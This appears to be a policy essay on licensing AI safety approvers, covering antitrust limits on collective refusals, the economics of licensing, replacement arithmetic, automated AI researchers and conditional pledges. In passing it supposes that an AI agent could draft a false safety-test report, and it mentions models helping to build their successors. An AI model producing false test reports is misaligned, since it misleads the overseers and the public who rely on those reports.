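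Professional associations don't have this exemption, because their members often sell services as independent businesses. The U.S. Supreme Court had already ruled in 1975 that a county bar association's minimum fees, which the state bar enforced with the threat of discipline, amounted to price fixing. In 1986 it ruled against Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and deny patients proper care, but the court compared this with the engineers' argument and rejected it. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Many people thought the fees were far too low, but the court held that a good cause did not excuse a boycott by independent contractors.

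Most AI researchers are employees, so the exemption suits them better than it suited those dentists and lawyers. Their claim to it would be strongest if they acted through a union, such as the one Google DeepMind's staff are trying to get recognised in London, and if the dispute concerned their own work. A professional society that also admitted founders, executives and consultants would have a weaker claim.

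A union can lose the exemption too. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allen Bradley Co v. Local Union No International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers* (1945), New York electricians had agreed with local manufacturers and contractors to keep electrical equipment made elsewhere out of the city. The union wanted jobs and good wages for its members, but it broke the law by combining with businesses to monopolise the market.

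The table applies these cases to some things that AI researchers might do together in the United States. A court would look closely at the facts of each one.

| Joint action | Likely position under competition law |
|---|---|
| Employees of one company refuse to sign false test reports | Probably exempt as a dispute over their own work |
| A professional society expels members who sign false reports | Probably lawful, because honest reports help customers to compare products |
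| A society forbids its members at every company to work on models above a certain size | Risky, because it restricts what companies can produce and safety is no defence |
| A union agrees with several AI companies to keep a competitor's models off the market | Probably illegal |
| A state board run by evaluators reserves all AI testing for its own licence holders | Open to challenge unless the state reviews and approves the decision |

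AI companies have a similar problem. Some legal experts think an industry-wide pause could be an illegal restriction of output, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would exempt some cooperation on safety from antitrust law. OpenAI's head of policy didn't expect to need a waiver, while the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of the idea. If the companies need an exemption to pause together, a professional society that ordered its members to stop work at all of them would probably need one too.

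Even where the exemption applies, it protects researchers only from competition law and doesn't stop a company from replacing them. A single approver who refuses to sign shouldn't need the exemption, because one person acting alone has not agreed with anyone to restrain trade.

### What licensing does to pay, entry and quality

Economists have mostly been critical of licensing. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises its average wage by about 15% and reduces employment in it by about 29%. Customers valued the licensed service more, but only enough to offset about 80% of the increase in price. Workers' higher pay covered only about 60% of the cost of the extra training. Kleiner and Soltas put the overall loss at about 12% of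 the occupation's total value to workers and customers.

Blair and Chung (2019) got a similar result for entry with a different method. In *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, they compared workers on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by between 17% and 27%.

The evidence on whether licensing improves quality is more mixed. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato and colleagues, 2024) studied people who hired electricians, plumbers and other home-service workers through an online platform. Customers paid much more attention to prices and reviews than to licences. Where licensing rules were stricter, prices were higher but customers were no more satisfied. But *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) found that early twentieth-century American laws requiring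 midwives to hold licences reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. Reviews written after a job are poor protection against fatal mistakes.

Frontier AI seems more like midwifery, because a model's worst failures could be irreversible and most of the people harmed would not have chosen the product. But the midwifery laws set standards for a job that people already knew how to do well. AI testing has no settled practice, so a demanding exam could bring the drawbacks of licensing without much of the benefit.

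The estimates by Kleiner and Soltas also can't be applied directly to AI, because they come from occupations that only some states license. That excludes doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. If a broad AI licence had the same effect, a field with 1,000 safety testers would shrink to about 710, which would be a serious loss if the aim was to have more people looking for dangers. A licence required only for a few approvers would not change the number of testers.

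The charge that a licence would protect insiders is strongest when the licence is broad and the large companies write its standards. Yildirim reported that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, called the leading companies' requests for antitrust exemptions "a cartel by another name". Gomez competes with those companies, but the worry is reasonable. If only people who had spent ten years at a frontier company could become approvers, a new company would have to hire one of its rivals' former employees, probably at a very high price. Texas's first rules for software engineers show how easily a board can rely on long experience when it has no better test of competence.

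A narrow licence could avoid most of the problem. The board shouldn't limit the number of approvers or require experience at particular companies, and it should let several small companies share an approver. The entrance test could cover the rules on honest reporting, the minimum tests and how to read the records, which a good evaluator could learn in weeks. This would let in some approvers of modest technical ability, but that is probably better than having too few. The company or the referee can correct an approver who misunderstands a test, whereas a company that can choose among only three licensed people has a good chance of knowing which of them will sign.

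## Working out whether a refusal would stop the work

When an approver refuses to sign, the company will look for someone else to sign. A refusal stops the work only if everyone else the company could turn to would also refuse. Much of the case for licensing AI researchers depends on the claim that a licence would lead the others to refuse too.

### The replacement argument

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes a hypothetical company whose AI hiring tool turns out to discriminate against minorities. Fixing the tool might make it perform worse. The developers tell management, which may ignore them or threaten to replace them. The researchers generalised this example from developers who had approached them at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs.

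They call this a social dilemma because society would do best if every developer refused, but each developer would lose too much by refusing. Companies have a similar problem, because a company that takes time over ethics may lose business to one that doesn't.

Strümke and colleagues propose a compulsory licence, with a single code of ethics, for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems. Employers would know that any replacement had to follow the same code, so the chance of replacing a developer who refused would be "very small". Strümke and colleagues expect this to solve the companies' problem too, since no company could gain an advantage from unethical work if nobody would do it.

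They also write that medicine's code lets doctors refuse "without the fear of repercussions". That is too strong, as Sheila Horn's dismissal by the New York Times shows, and they concede in a footnote that the system isn't foolproof. But the replacement argument holds even if doctors and developers can be dismissed for refusing, because a company that dismisses the first person who refuses still can't go ahead if all the others refuse too.

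### How many people the employer has to ask

The condition for a single refusal is the one used earlier. On self-interest alone, an employee does better to refuse when

*p* × *C* > *J*,

where *p* is the chance of discipline, *C* the loss from exclusion and *J* the loss from dismissal. A licence makes this true for more people, and so raises the share who refuse.

Suppose that each person the employer asks refuses with probability *r*, whatever the others do. The employer always asks at least one person, and with probability *r* it has to start again. The average number of people it asks, *N*, is therefore 1 + *rN*, which gives

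*N* = 1 / (1 − *r*).

This assumes the employer never runs out of people to ask. The last column of the table shows what happens if it has only 20.

| Chance that each person refuses (*r*) | Average number asked before one agrees | Chance that all 20 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 82% |

If the chance that each person refuses, *r*, is 0.2, the first person asked usually agrees and the work is barely delayed. At 0.9, if each person takes a day to decide, the delay is about two working weeks. At 0.99 it would be nearly five months, and a company with 20 approvers would probably run out of them first. A code that nine people in ten obey may therefore only delay the company, because a few willing people are enough to get the work done.

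Real refusals aren't independent. An employer starts with the people it expects to agree, such as someone who needs a work visa or wants a promotion. A dismissal may then frighten the next person into signing, or several resignations may make signing shameful. Concern for colleagues can also lead someone to sign, as it reportedly did with Edward Sullivan in the Adams case.

A clear rule can also lead everyone to make the same decision, as the North Carolina medical board's statement on executions did. Suppose *r* is 0.9 on average, but in nine disputes out of ten everybody refuses, and in the tenth nobody does. The chance that all 20 refuse is then 90%, compared with 12% if they decided independently. A rule against false test reports might have this effect because approvers would agree on when it applied, but a rule against "unethical development" probably wouldn't.

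### Substitutes outside the licence

The arithmetic covers only people who need a licence to do the work. If the employer can use someone without one, it hardly matters how many licence holders would refuse.

If licensed staff refuse a task, unlicensed staff are the easiest substitute. Strümke and colleagues accept that their plan fails as long as companies "can claim that their employees are not AI developers". A company could give the disputed task to a data analyst or a product manager, or divide it into pieces that each look harmless. Reserving one identifiable act for licence holders, such as approving a release, is easier than reserving "development".

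Offices abroad are harder to cover. An American licence would not bind Google DeepMind's large staff in London, for example. A law that applies wherever a company sells a model would cover one built abroad, but not one that the company uses only for its own research in another country.

Rival companies have already replaced each other in military work. When Google gave up Project Maven, Palantir took it over, according to Obsolete. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon deal that lacked guarantees against the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and OpenAI took its place. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gives this kind of competition as the reason no company wants to slow down alone. Obsolete replies that the rivals' employees have leverage too, and that one group's refusal sets an example for the next.

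A rival is a poor substitute in the case of the failed test, however, because it can sell its own model but can't sign the report on this one. If the law covers every company that sells frontier models in the country, the rival also needs an approver's signature. The replacement argument is therefore stronger for a duty that applies to each model than for a refusal to serve a particular customer.

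Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general gap at about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Companies with closed models may have stronger ones that they haven't released, so the true gaps could be longer.

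Suppose an approver blocks a closed model because it could help criminals break into banks. On these figures, an open-weight developer might publish a model with similar abilities about six months later. The refusal would still give the banks that time to repair their software, which could be very valuable, but it wouldn't permanently keep criminals from getting the ability. If the fault were specific to the blocked model, such as a tendency to deceive its users, an open-weight rival would matter much less.

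### AI agents as replacements

A company may eventually not need another person to replace a researcher who refuses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

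The agents are less reliable when they work alone. Udinmwen (2026) reported on OpenAI's figures that November in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

AI models also seem better at running a test than at inventing one. The evaluator METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A company could probably replace a junior tester who runs a fixed set of tests sooner than a researcher who works out what to test. In the example of the failed test, an agent could already draft the false report. A model may refuse, but the company can retrain it or use another one.

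Even partial automation may be speeding up research considerably. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

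### Whether AI workers' power is near its peak

Obsolete argues that AI researchers are powerful now because companies can't train better models without them, but that the researchers are working to end that dependence. Once AI can do the research, a company can buy computer chips instead of paying its most expensive staff. The researchers then lose their leverage before most other workers do. Automation would also raise *J*, because fewer companies would be hiring when a researcher was dismissed.

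*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the point at which this would happen as the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team without AI. All the forecasters expect such a system in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

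This forecast deserves some caution. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data showed, and 41 times as long as Google's.

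But AI agents are fairly clearly improving. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed the length of task that AI can complete doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), found some abilities still growing exponentially. If agents' performance on real work now lags the benchmarks by a factor of 33, and it doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark estimates in about 20 months. Naam disputes that rate for real work, since he found performance there improving much more slowly than the forecasts.

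The best reply to the argument about peak power is that the leverage from a legally required signature doesn't depend on scarce skills. Structural engineers have used software to calculate loads for decades, but a building still needs an engineer's seal. If the law required a licensed person to approve each frontier model, the company would need that person even if AI had done all the research. The requirement would also fit OpenAI's description of its own work, in which people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" systems.

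Automation could even give the approver more leverage. If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, it loses as much progress in a two-week delay as it used to lose in four weeks. But this also gives the company more reason to press the approver, or to ask the legislature to abolish the requirement.

The signature will lose its value if the approver can't understand what they are signing. An approver can read 50 pages of results, but one who gets 50,000 pages from a team of agents must trust a summary, probably written by another AI. The law could limit what the approver certifies to a few checks that a person can repeat. A rule about releases also leaves out research inside the company, where one model may already be helping to build the next. To cover that research, the law would have to require a signature before the company gave a model control of it.

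### How long a profession takes to form

Medicine, the model that Strümke and colleagues recommend, took generations to become a profession in the modern sense. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847, and states were still setting up licensing in the 1880s. Software engineers had a faster start but less success. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society began their joint work in 1993, the national exam followed 20 years later, and it was discontinued six years after that.

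AI researchers may not have that long. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is 15 months away, and Lifland and colleagues expect one sooner. Britain's consortium on AI assurance will finish its first year in mid-2027, and the code of ethics it was set up to write is voluntary. Illinois won't require audits until January 2028. If the 2027 forecasts are right, the code and the audits could both arrive after AI has replaced many of the researchers a new profession would have organised.

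This objection is serious for the plan by Strümke and colleagues, which can't protect anybody until there is a unified profession, national registers and agreed values. It is less serious for a narrow signature rule. Massachusetts passed its law on gas work less than four months after the 2018 explosions, although the final regulations took until 2021. The state could act quickly because it already had licensed engineers. A government that wanted AI approvers soon could appoint the first ones itself, as Britain appoints reservoir engineers to panels, and introduce the exam later.

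### Conditional pledges

Researchers could also try to organise a collective refusal without waiting for a law. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge that takes effect only if at least *N* employees at every frontier AI company sign it. For at least *K* months after that, each signatory would stop working to make models more capable. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

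A secure website would check where people worked and keep their names secret until the pledge took effect. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of signatories at each company, without naming the companies. The proposal is inspired by synthetic biologists who voluntarily stopped work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

A pledge like this is designed to make each person's refusal depend on the others'. Nobody has to refuse first, and a company would find it much harder to dismiss 200 researchers at once than to dismiss one. Unlike an ordinary petition, it also commits people to an action that could put their jobs at risk. A large number of signatures might influence governments even if the pledge never took effect.

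The condition is hard to meet, though. The proposed list has seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, whose staff may face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. If *N* were 100, and six companies had 500 signatories each but the seventh had 40, the pledge would not take effect. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make it easier to trigger, but would leave those rivals free to continue. If *N* were low, companies could carry on with the staff who hadn't signed.

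Joining is risky too. According to the proposal, there is probably no completely safe way to verify a work email address, so an employer might discover who had signed. Once the pledge took effect, signatories could lose their jobs, and some could lose their visas. They would also need a way to withdraw, at least when they changed employer, but if they could withdraw freely, many might do so as the count approached *N*. No board could punish them for breaking the pledge, so *p* × *C* would be zero.

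A commenter on the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The reply was that companies still need their researchers, but that researchers may not have much longer to make a major difference. Researchers could at least organise a pledge faster than they could establish a profession, perhaps within months.

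A smaller pledge inside one company would help the researcher with the failed test more. Each tester could promise not to take over a report that a colleague had refused to sign because it was false, if most of the other testers promised the same. They wouldn't need to stop any other work or involve a competitor, and the company couldn't get the report signed by asking another tester. But unless the law required a licensed person to sign the report, the manager could still sign it.
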